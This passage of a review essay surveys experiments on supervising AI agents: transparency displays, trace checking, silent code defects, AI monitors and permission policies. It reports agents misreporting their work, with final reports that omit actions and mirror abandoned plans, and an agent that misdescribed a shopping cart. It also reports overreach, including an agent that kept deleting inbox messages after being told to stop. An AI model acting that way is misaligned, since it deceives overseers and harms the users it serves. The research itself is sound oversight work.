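People who use today's agents complain about having too much to read, while most of these experiments found that transparency added no workload. Both can be true, because the experimental displays were much shorter. In the first convoy experiment, RoboLeader's fullest message was about 13 words long. Even at that length, all 18 messages in the three missions would total fewer than 250 words, or about a minute's reading. The follow-up's messages were longer, but each covered only the hazards relevant to one decision. A complete trace of the agent's search for Seattle Aquarium prices would take far longer to read and would concern only one question.

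The information also saved some work, because people judging a proposal didn't have to search for its basis when the display showed it alongside. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that this left them with less to hold in memory. In terms of the cost model for delegated jobs, these displays raised the chance of catching an error and hardly changed the time spent checking.

The people who supervised RoboLeader had trained for about an hour and a half and had to score at least 90 percent on a test before they could begin. They knew every icon and had practiced every task, and they then made the same kind of decision, with the same two possible answers, 18 times. By contrast, a person who opens a new agent's trace has to learn its format while reading it, and the trace from their next task may look quite different.

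Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulator then paused the mission until they had decided. In real work, the time they spent thinking would have taken time away from their other duties. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists timely intervention as one requirement of effective oversight, because an agent acts fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread quickly.

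Wright and colleagues asked for workload ratings once, after all three missions, and such a rating can miss a short period of overload. The work was also already demanding, with average mental demand ratings of 73 to 80 out of 100 across the three groups, so a few extra words would have had little effect on the ratings.

Longer displays may increase workload. In one of the two reviewed experiments that found higher workload, people guided a robot while it explained itself in text. The increase was mainly in ratings of physical demand, and the researchers suspected that participants were reporting the effort of reading.

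Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments with licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room, also in the review, had a more worrying result. In the first two, operators could see the automation's activity displayed beside the equipment it controlled, and also got spoken and written reports. They found the work easier and responded faster when something went wrong. In the third experiment, an agent started up the whole plant by itself, and separate displays showed its current step, past and current activities, alerts and upcoming actions.

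Those displays are the closest thing in this research to a current agent's activity log. Operators using them reported no extra workload and no better awareness, but they detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may have lacked the capacity to monitor the agent and the plant together, and that the separate displays drew their attention.

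A display may still have a drawback even if workload ratings stay the same, because people can keep their effort constant by checking less, perhaps without noticing.

### A partner who reports only when finished

In the transparency experiments, the agent's role stayed the same while its explanations changed. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, instead varied how much the agent decided and kept it nearly silent. They used a computer game called Blocks World for Teams.

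The game has nine rooms containing colored blocks, and a team of two must deliver blocks to a drop zone in a given order of colors. In this experiment a person controlled one player and gave commands to a software agent that controlled the other. The two players could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in its current room. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played the game with each of four versions of the agent:

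1. The person ordered every small action, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block.
2. One command covered several actions, such as going to a room and entering it.
3. The person told the agent to find or deliver a color, and the agent decided where to search.
4. The person gave one command to achieve the goal, and the agent chose its own colors and did the rest.

Johnson and colleagues wanted to see whether a competent agent could still be a poor partner if it wasn't designed to coordinate. The agent made no mistakes in any version. It remembered everything it had seen, searched the nearest unsearched room and reported when it had finished what the person had asked, but it did not report what it had found on the way or what it was doing.

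As the agent took over more decisions, participants gave fewer commands and ranked each version as less demanding than the one before. Opacity, the difficulty of telling what the agent was doing and would do next, also rose steadily.

Teams made more errors with the fourth version. The person and the agent sometimes carried blocks of the same color, which wasted one player's effort and hardly ever happened with the other versions. The agent also got in the person's way at doorways far more often. In the whole experiment, teams lost ten blocks by dropping them in a hallway or delivering them in the wrong order, five of them with the fourth version. All ten losses were the people's errors.

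The evidence on overall speed is much weaker than the evidence on coordination. Average completion times improved up to an intermediate level of autonomy and then got worse, but the differences were not statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues also reported that 83 percent of participants had their fastest time with an agent other than the most autonomous one, but chance alone would have produced about 75 percent if all four versions had been equally good. Times varied by around 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical duplicated effort wasted about 30 seconds, so 24 participants were too few to establish how autonomy affected overall speed.

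Preferences were clearer. Fifteen of the 24 participants thought their team had performed best with the third version, and four chose the fourth. The third was also the version people most wanted to play with again. They liked, among other things, that it was predictable and that it was automatic but left them in control. One praised its low burden, although the fourth version needed fewer commands. Johnson and colleagues took this as a hint that there are kinds of burden other than giving commands. Guessing what a partner is doing would be an obvious example.

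The third version's display was no better than the fourth's, but its users knew which color the agent was seeking because they had chosen it. Giving commands was also their main source of information, and the fourth version did not replace that information when it stopped needing commands. A line saying "I am fetching the red block" might have removed most of the fourth version's errors, but the experiment did not test this. Its results therefore apply only to an agent that gains autonomy without telling users what it is doing. Johnson and colleagues did not claim that high autonomy causes these problems when an agent communicates well.

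Unlike these players, the parent with the aquarium question does not work alongside the agent on her own share of the task. A silent agent therefore cannot get in her way, as it can when a player meets it in a doorway. A programmer can have the players' problem if he and his agent edit the same file at the same time.

### Plays, manual control or both

Blocks World for Teams fixed the level of autonomy for each round, whereas Miller and Parasuraman's playbook is based on the idea that the supervisor should choose it as she goes. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested this idea with a game called RoboFlag. Each participant supervised up to eight simulated robots and tried to capture the flag of an opponent with the same number of robots.

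Participants could direct the robots by calling a play, an automated behavior that the robots carried out themselves, or by manually setting points for a robot to travel to. Some conditions allowed only one kind of control, and others allowed both. According to the paper's title, the flexible interface improved the combined performance of the person and the robots.

Calling a play spares a supervisor from steering eight robots at once, and being able to set waypoints as well gives the supervisor an alternative when a play doesn't fit the situation. Later work with the game points to the same weakness in automation-only control, since people had more difficulty when they could use only automated behaviors and commanded fewer robots.

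These experiments test only part of the playbook proposal. Participants could call a ready-made behavior or take manual control, which is a simpler choice than modifying a play, for example by forbidding one route and leaving the rest to the software. The benefit might come from having manual control as a fallback, in which case almost any interface that let people override the robots would produce it. Miller, a proponent of playbooks, was also one of the researchers.

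Flexibility adds work, because the supervisor must decide which kind of control to use and then switch to it. Kirlik's helicopter pilots often left a flexible autopilot in one mode, and his model suggested that switching was not worth the time it took. RoboFlag's result implies that choosing and switching took little enough effort in that game for flexibility to be worthwhile. A playbook with hundreds of plays, or one that took ten seconds to search, might not do as well.

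### Errors on a schedule

Scripting the agent makes these experiments precise, but it also makes the supervisor's job unusual. Mercado and colleagues' agent was wrong in three of eight missions, and RoboLeader was wrong in a third of its suggestions, so attentive participants soon had reason to be careful. Most workplaces would not keep using an agent that erred this often. The dangerous case in Norman's account was an autopilot that had performed well for years, which an afternoon's experiment cannot reproduce. Error rates this high may therefore make people look more vigilant than they would be at work.

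Three of the 76 people whom Wright and colleagues recruited for the first convoy experiment fell asleep during their session, as did two of the 73 recruited for the next. The researchers excluded them, so the published averages cover only people who stayed awake. The sessions lasted about two hours after the training and had no consequences outside the laboratory, so they could not show how trust grows over months, how skill fades, or how carefully people check when their own money is at stake.

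Most participants also had no professional experience of the work. Twelve of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used students or other laypeople, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. This is less of a drawback for studying ordinary users of agents than for studying soldiers or pilots, but students who have just passed a test on the system also differ from ordinary users.

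RoboLeader's bad suggestions all recommended a detour the convoy should not take, and its supervisor always had the information to see this. Its stated reasons also reported the information actually behind each suggestion. A language-model agent's stated reason may be false, and checking it against known facts would then help only if the supervisor knew the relevant fact. Experiments with truthful scripts cannot measure how much protection against bad suggestions remains when the explanation itself may be wrong.

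RoboLeader's supervisors could only accept or reject each suggestion. They could not ask for a route that avoided both the fog and the bridge, or tell the agent to ignore reports more than two hours old. In Blocks World for Teams, people could direct the agent in several ways but learned almost nothing from it. None of these experiments varied both what an agent revealed and how a person could redirect it, so they don't show whether knowing a report's age would have helped someone who could act on it.

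## Experiments on checking the work of AI agents

Experimenters can check a real language-model agent's work, give it to participants, and count how many of the agent's errors the participants catch. Unlike the scripted agents in simulators, a real agent makes its own mistakes, and its account of what it did may also be wrong.

### A pizza, some recipes and an aquarium

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents. The first study used the program's usual controls and trace, which shows only a short summary of each collapsed step.

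In an hour-long session, each participant ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, to save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to an alphabetized file, and to answer a question about Seattle Aquarium passes. They could change the plan and try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems, person and agent together failed one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task, and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. The scoring was generous, since the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something different.

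In the pizza failure, the participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed two. In most of the recipe failures, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was visible on the screen.

In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error, made six times, was to estimate the youth price when it could not find it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Only two participants learned that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, one because the program asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the official website.

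The agent was slow, so participants wanted to leave it running and come back later. When they came back, they found the trace long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. People who check this way can catch absurd results but can miss plausible errors, such as a youth price that is wrong by three dollars.

Participants also disagreed about what counted as correct. One received five of the six relevant recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Of the three who noticed that aquarium prices changed from day to day, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices, so an agent would have had to ask to satisfy all three.

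This study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to the trace. The participants were new to the program and busy with three tasks, but they were better prepared than most of the public would be, and they had volunteered to test what they were checking.

### Judging the process or the result

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarizing a finished run. Twelve people took part, eight of whom had been in the first study. They saw a question, the agent's answer and one of the summaries, and could open the full trace. They then judged the answer correct or incorrect, or said they had too little information to decide.

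The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined in order. The citation summary briefly explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, each checked or unchecked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For a Friday train ticket, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for Friday trains.

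| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly, out of 23 | 9 (39%) | 12 (52%) | 15 (65%) |
| Right answers judged correctly, out of 12 | 11 (92%) | 10 (83%) | 12 (100%) |
| Average seconds per answer | 391 | 390 | 525 |
| Times people went back to the original trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One explained, "I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart helps a reviewer judge whether the approach was right, but here most of the approaches were sensible and the agent made its errors in carrying them out.

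Evidence could persuade people in the same way. Some people accepted a wrong answer because the display had screenshots for every point they could think of, even though they had not opened all of them.

Removing the process made judging harder, though. One participant complained that in the list of requirements the "context is very torn apart". People returned to the original trace most often with this design and took about a third longer. Participants also used the process to find real errors, and one realized from the sequence of decisions that the agent had never read a review to check whether the reviewer had a child, which the question required.

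The ranking of the three designs is uncertain because the best and worst differ by only six judgments. Each design also had its own questions, so the errors shown with the requirements list may have been easier to find. Participants disagreed about the designs too. On average they liked the original Magentic-UI trace least, but the eight who also ranked the designs for checking an answer put it first because it was the most detailed.

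### A faster display that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the designs. They put the requirements and assumptions below the full trace and linked each one to the passage or screenshot that supported it. Each requirement had a green check if the agent had met it, a red X if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if it remained unknown. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

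The table gives the difference between the displays as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
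| Seconds per answer | 233 | 221 | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Seconds to reject a wrong answer | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that the new display helped people find errors faster. The average saving was 41 seconds, but the interval includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no saving. The rise in confidence among people who had missed an error is the only effect in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does.

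The averages in the paper imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary trace and the new display, so the redesign did not help them catch more errors. The small gain in overall accuracy came from the correct answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace. In terms of the cost model for delegated jobs, the redesign may have reduced the time spent checking, but it did not change the chance of catching an error. The confidence result is based on the 11 errors that participants missed with each display.

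The green checks may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers added the checks, highlights and links by hand to imitate software that did not yet exist. They followed the agent's trace even where it was false, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check. Software that relied on the trace would make the same mistake. It would also misplace some highlights that the researchers placed correctly, so the study may overstate how well an automatic version would work.

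Participants tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and to miss errors elsewhere. Many redid the task themselves in the browser, which probably made the results for the two displays more similar. Several participants said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### What the agent assumed and what it never found

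A trace records only an agent's actions, so it does not show omissions, which accounted for some of the worst errors in these studies. For example, if an agent leaves the aquarium's residency box empty, a list of clicks will not show that. A line stating "Assumes you do not live in Washington State" shows the omission to the user, the only person who knows whether it matters.

The agent's assumptions also had little to do with the family, because it took whichever path was easier. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that visitors to Seattle Children's Museum were Washington residents and that visitors to the aquarium were not. The museum shows all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's site requires checking a box to see resident prices. Similarly, the benchmark that supplied the test questions has an official answer about shipping prices that assumes a non-residential address, because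 changing the address type requires checking a box.

Participants liked the list of assumptions, and a few used it to find errors. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One participant ranked the requirements list first for this reason, saying that the flowchart and citations had conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any". Missing information calls for a different response from contradictory information. If the aquarium's site gives no youth price, the parent can call and ask, but if it gives a price that differs from the agent's, the agent's answer is wrong.

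Sources the agent did not consult are harder to show. Citations direct reviewers to the sources the agent used, and one participant objected that this made it hard to validate an answer any other way. In the third study, every participant thought the agent had not searched thoroughly enough on at least one task. One said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest summarizing dead ends, or running a task in several ways and showing the range of answers, but they did not test either idea.

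All of this makes a trace longer, and participants already found the new display crowded. The list of assumptions also has to be thorough. Two participants became suspicious when it contained few or none, which was sensible, since someone has to recognize an assumption before listing it. A researcher identified the assumptions in these studies, but an agent that never considers residency can't report that it assumed anything about it.

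### What an agent's own report leaves out

Many supervisors read only the agent's closing message, not the trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of the agent's work these messages report. They used records of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. For each session, they compared the agent's plan, the log of its actions, and its final report. The program that runs the agent records the log automatically, so the agent cannot embellish it.

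The final reports mentioned about one in 11 actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log from the report alone, it recovered about a fifth. Neither figure depended on whether the developer later had to correct the work, so a report's coverage does not help predict whether the work will need correction.

These numbers sound worse than they are. Sessions averaged about 65 actions and reports about four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. A report that mentioned running the tests would get credit for one test run even if the agent had run them ten times. A summary is also supposed to omit minor details, such as every file an agent opened. It matters more whether the summary omits important choices, which this measure does not address.

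Agents' reports generally did not resemble their plans more than their actions, but the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan. So when an agent departs from a plan its supervisor approved, its report may mislead the supervisor. The comparison is coarse because it sorts all work into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands.

Some agents also display their reasoning as they work, which might reveal a hidden choice. Only 670 of the sessions contained any such text, and its median length was 40 characters. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich inferred that the records held summaries of the reasoning, not the reasoning itself. In other systems, the reasoning is so long that people struggle to follow it.

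Even complete reasoning may not be faithful, meaning that the reasons a model gives may differ from how it reached its answer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research that found this in language models, as do Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, but neither team measured it in agents. The pizza order shows a simpler failure, in which the agent misdescribed its own action. A supervisor can catch that by looking at the cart. She has no similar way to check a stated reason, so a claim linked to a screenshot or log entry is usually more useful to her than an explanation.

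Better displays can make logs easier to search. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a test in which eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about two agent runs, viewing one run in a new interface and the other in an existing dashboard. The questions covered things like how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. This is a fair test of finding information, but it doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong result, since the experimenter had told them what to look for.

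### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can check an agent's work by running it and seeing what happens. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, such as totaling customers' bills or merging a timetable. The agent wrote correct code for two of the tasks. For another two, it wrote faulty code that failed the automatic checks, with a comment that explained the problem. For the remaining two, it wrote code with a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks.

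The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They still resolved only 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results.

In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a canceled charge would reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance would not be zero. The researchers traced how each of the 43 unresolved cases went wrong.

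| How the participant missed or failed to fix the defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added a general check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

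Most people who missed a defect had made some effort to find one, but they usually lacked a specific idea of how the code might be wrong. This also explains why asking the agent to check its own work did little good, since the person was relying on the agent to think of a test as well as write the code.

The 39 percent figure reflects the choice of defects as much as the participants. Nine of 12 people caught the billing error, but only one of 12 caught the timetable error, in which the code merged two classes if one ended at the same minute the other began. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of silent defects and beginners 17 percent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

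### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly do, such as reading the code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. The three often did not match.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had resolved a defect. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79 percent), the participant rated their confidence that the final code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the timetable code, which almost everyone got wrong, was 4.1. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better guide, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other,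 and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved.

Participants' activity was also a poor guide to whether they succeeded. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did at least one check beyond those required, so a company that logged clicks and test runs would have concluded that nearly all its programmers were supervising the agent. People who resolved a defect spent a larger share of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8, partly because they had to fix what they found. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successful cases from failures.

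The participants resolved 28 percent of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three, after receiving feedback on how their earlier code had actually performed. They made extra checks as often as before, but targeted them better and understood the results better. Everyone received this feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) that came directly after code that had failed its checks, but one of 11 (9 percent) when a correct task came in between. This fits the researchers' earlier interviews, in which people said that an obvious mistake made them pay attention again.

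The evidence is still weak, because the 11 cases came from six people and the difference was only just statistically significant. Across all the tasks, people resolved about the same share of silent defects whether the defect came before the visible failure (39 percent) or after it (40 percent). The two breakdowns also differ by one resolved defect, since 40 percent of 35 cases is 14 and the smaller groups add up to 13. One more success among the 11 cases would have doubled the lower rate. The idea is plausible and would be easy to test with more people.

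The seeded defects were more frequent than most programmers would encounter at work, and the programs were far smaller. In a real project, errors could go unnoticed in more places, but programmers would also have colleagues, better tests and a reason to care about the result. Some participants admitted that they checked less because nothing was at stake.

### Giving the search to a monitor

If people don't know where to look, software might tell them. A monitor is a second AI system that reads an agent's work and picks out what the supervisor should examine. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, present AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that an agent did not raise with its user, and point to the evidence for them. It has three parts, each with 100 examples from software engineering:

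- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's documentation and left its code alone. The monitor has to find the choices in the code that the documentation no longer covers. One such choice might be how to score unanswered questions in a test of AI models, which can reverse their ranking.
- In SilentSwap, they kept the documentation and made five changes to the code, each of which altered a documented behavior but passed the project's existing tests. They wrote a separate test for every change to prove that it had a real effect.
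- In FeedbackTrace, they took real sessions between developers and coding agents and cut each one off just before the developer objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that drew the objection, for example a cleanup step that might delete data the developer wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models from five families, first with the original files or history and then with an organized version, in which ordinary software had grouped related evidence and linked the groups. In a session history, for instance, a group holds a request, the actions that followed and the agent's response. Scores run from 0 to 1.

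| What the monitor had to do | Original material, lowest to highest model | Organized evidence, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: identify the missing requirements | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| SilentSwap: locate the changed code | 0.26 to 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace: describe the decision the user objected to | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace: cite at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.61 |

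Organizing the evidence improved results for most models and measures, but it helped much more with locating changed code than with understanding real sessions. The best monitors cited a correct piece of evidence in 61 of the 100 sessions. Longer sessions were harder for the monitors, as they are for people. Three models working from the original histories found correct evidence in about 67 percent of the shortest third of sessions and 42 percent of the longest third.

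The sessions in this test all contained a decision worth raising. In actual use, a monitor would also read many that did not, and every needless alert would take up the supervisor's time. So the researchers gave three of the monitors a mix of 50 examples that warranted an alert and 50 that did not. False alarm rates ranged from 12 to 88 percent. On the real sessions, with organized evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94 percent of those that warranted an alert and 84 percent of those that did not. GLM-5.3 flagged fewer of both, at 54 percent and 16 percent.

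Suppose, for illustration, that one session in ten contains a decision the user should see. Out of 100 sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna would flag about 85, nine of them correctly. GLM-5.3 would flag about 20, about five of them correctly, and miss nearly half of the decisions that mattered. GPT-5.6 Luna would therefore save the user almost no reading, while GLM-5.3 would save a great deal, provided the user doesn't assume that the work in unflagged sessions is sound.

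### Who checks the monitor

Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three monitors that had organized evidence and found that in roughly 70 to 80 percent of the cases involving code, the monitor had processed the relevant passage but failed to identify why it mattered. More information would therefore not prevent most of these failures. Five of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants also failed to recognize the defect when their own tests exposed it. The monitors might do better with more time to reason, since most ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off and the others had it set low.

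Two AI judges produced six of the benchmark's nine scores, so their work also needs checking. They mostly agreed about which monitors were better, but on one measure of how well monitors locate code changes, their scores differed by about 0.10 on average, which is larger than many of the improvements the benchmark is meant to detect. People checked the reference answers, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 92 to 94 percent of them.

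Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an AI judge was more lenient than a person. They asked a language model whether claims in agents' reports matched the logs, then had a person judge 99 of the same claims. The model accepted 66 and the person accepted 36, with only 29 accepted by both. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions about how often agents' reports are false. A monitor this lenient would be worse than none if its user stopped checking the agents' work herself.

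Asking a monitor to cite its evidence makes supervision somewhat easier, because the supervisor can check a short passage instead of reading everything. Sun and colleagues built a version of their monitor into the coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks, running each once with the monitor and once without. In one task, a change to the training data appeared to raise a model's accuracy from 71.7 to 75 percent. The agent reported the gain when it ran without the monitor. With the monitor, it traced the new data and found that eight of the 80 added examples were altered copies of test examples, which made the score unreliable. It told the user and kept the original version.

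Anyone could verify that finding by looking at the eight examples. But the five tasks were adapted from known problems, and single runs can't show how often the monitor would succeed. The researchers also didn't test whether the monitor helps people make better decisions. The green checks in Magentic-UI's redesigned display are a reason to doubt that it would do so automatically.

One way to test a monitor and the people who read its reports is to plant errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommended for testing human reviewers. SilentSwap provides a method for doing this in code. A company could make a change to its own software that passes every existing test, then check whether the monitor reports it and whether the person who reads the report acts on it.

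## Experiments on steering AI agents through plans, approvals and questions

A supervisor who spots a problem still needs a way to correct it. She can change the plan before the agent starts, refuse an action, check progress partway through, answer a question or send the agent back to an earlier step. Researchers have tested some of these controls with users, while others exist only as prototypes.

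### Agreeing on the goal

A plan can consist of sensible steps and still lead to the wrong result. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) therefore separates goals from tasks. A goal is an outcome the user wants, such as a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400. A task is a procedure that might achieve it, such as searching for flights and applying a coupon.

OrchVis is a prototype for supervising several agents. The user describes what she wants in ordinary language, and the program turns this into a tree of goals. For a trip to San Francisco, the top level shows only the flight, the hotel and the itinerary. She can open each one to see its smaller goals, and edit the wording and limits before any agent starts. The steps stay hidden unless she asks to see them, because Zhou expects people to look at outcomes first and examine the process only when a result seems wrong.

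Magentic-UI, by contrast, shows its user a list of steps. A list of goals is shorter and closer to what she cares about, but it gives her less chance to notice a poor method, such as taking prices from an unofficial website. Zhou has not yet tested OrchVis with users, so it's unclear whether people find more misunderstandings in a list of goals than in a list of steps. *Cocoa*, by Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), keeps planning and execution closer together by borrowing the layout of a computational notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. A person and an agent use it to plan and carry out research together.

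### Permission for each action, or rules set in advance

A supervisor can also set rules before the work starts, but writing them into the request may not be enough. In one incident, a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A permission system is meant to be stronger because separate software blocks an action until the user or a rule allows it.

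*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes this incident and reports an experiment on three such systems. The participants were 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which included sorting email and getting to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven were overreach, which means they went beyond the request. Examples of overreach were reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

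- In the first group, people approved or denied every action.
- In the second, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight run and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach.
- In the third, people wrote a policy before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

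| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Permission requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The policies blocked the least overreach. They blocked about 20 percentage points less than approving each action did, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 32. They also blocked about 15 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

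The policies were weak mainly because they left most decisions to be made case by case. Users chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went back to the users, who approved 133 of them, so users had approved 133 of the 148 cases that went ahead.

It's less clear why this group approved so much. Those who had chosen "never" for a category did not see its requests, so the people who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even as a share of all 245 cases, the group's own approvals come to 54 percent, compared with 40 and 46 percent in the other groups. Perhaps people who have written rules assume that any request reaching them has already been screened, but the experiment did not test this.

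Assignment was not fully random either, since 19 of the 35 people in the policy group joined after randomized recruitment had ended. Excluding them made the gaps slightly larger, at 25 and 19 points, but left only 16 people in the policy group.

The automated review group helps test whether fewer requests make people more careful. The model never blocked anything, so people made all the refusals in that group. They made 10 decisions instead of 18 and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8, but they refused no more of the overreach. This suggests that cutting the number of requests is not enough, though 18 requests in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

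Approving overreach is not always a mistake. When the assistant asked 109 people whether it should call the airport to confirm a flight, 98 said yes, and many of them may have thought the call was a good idea. Excluding that action, approval rates fall to 32, 40 and 61 percent, and the policy group still approves the most. The day was also imaginary, and nobody's money or privacy was at risk.

Both of the day's private-data actions were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them with no downside for the user. Only ten of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Participants couldn't have known what the assistant would try to do, and "ask" probably looked like the cautious choice. Yan objects that asking only postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

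Yan also built software that sorts a real agent's tools into categories so that rules can apply to them. The experiment did not use this software because its errors would have affected the comparison. In a separate test on 120 tools, "never" rules missed 14 percent of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others.

### When to stop for a check

Agents ask permission only for certain kinds of action, so an agent can make a long series of harmless but mistaken moves without asking. A checkpoint is a pause for the user to confirm that the work so far is right. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied where to put these pauses. Zhou also designed OrchVis.

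Researchers first watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks each, such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. People usually looked at the final result. If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let users take control at any time, but six people said this left them unsure when to look.

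In five of the 40 trials, people failed to identify an error. Two involved hotel bookings in which it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong. In the other three, which involved the cooking game Overcooked, people saw that something had gone wrong but could not find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

Zhou and colleagues then calculated when a check is worth the time. Suppose the user last confirmed the work *n* steps ago and each step succeeds with probability *p*. If the first error was at step *m*, she must inspect *m* steps to find it, and the agent must redo *n* − *m* + 1 steps. The expected time for this check and any repair is

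*c* + Σ *p*ᵐ⁻¹(1 − *p*)[*md* + (*n* − *m* + 1)*r*], summed over *m* from 1 to *n*,

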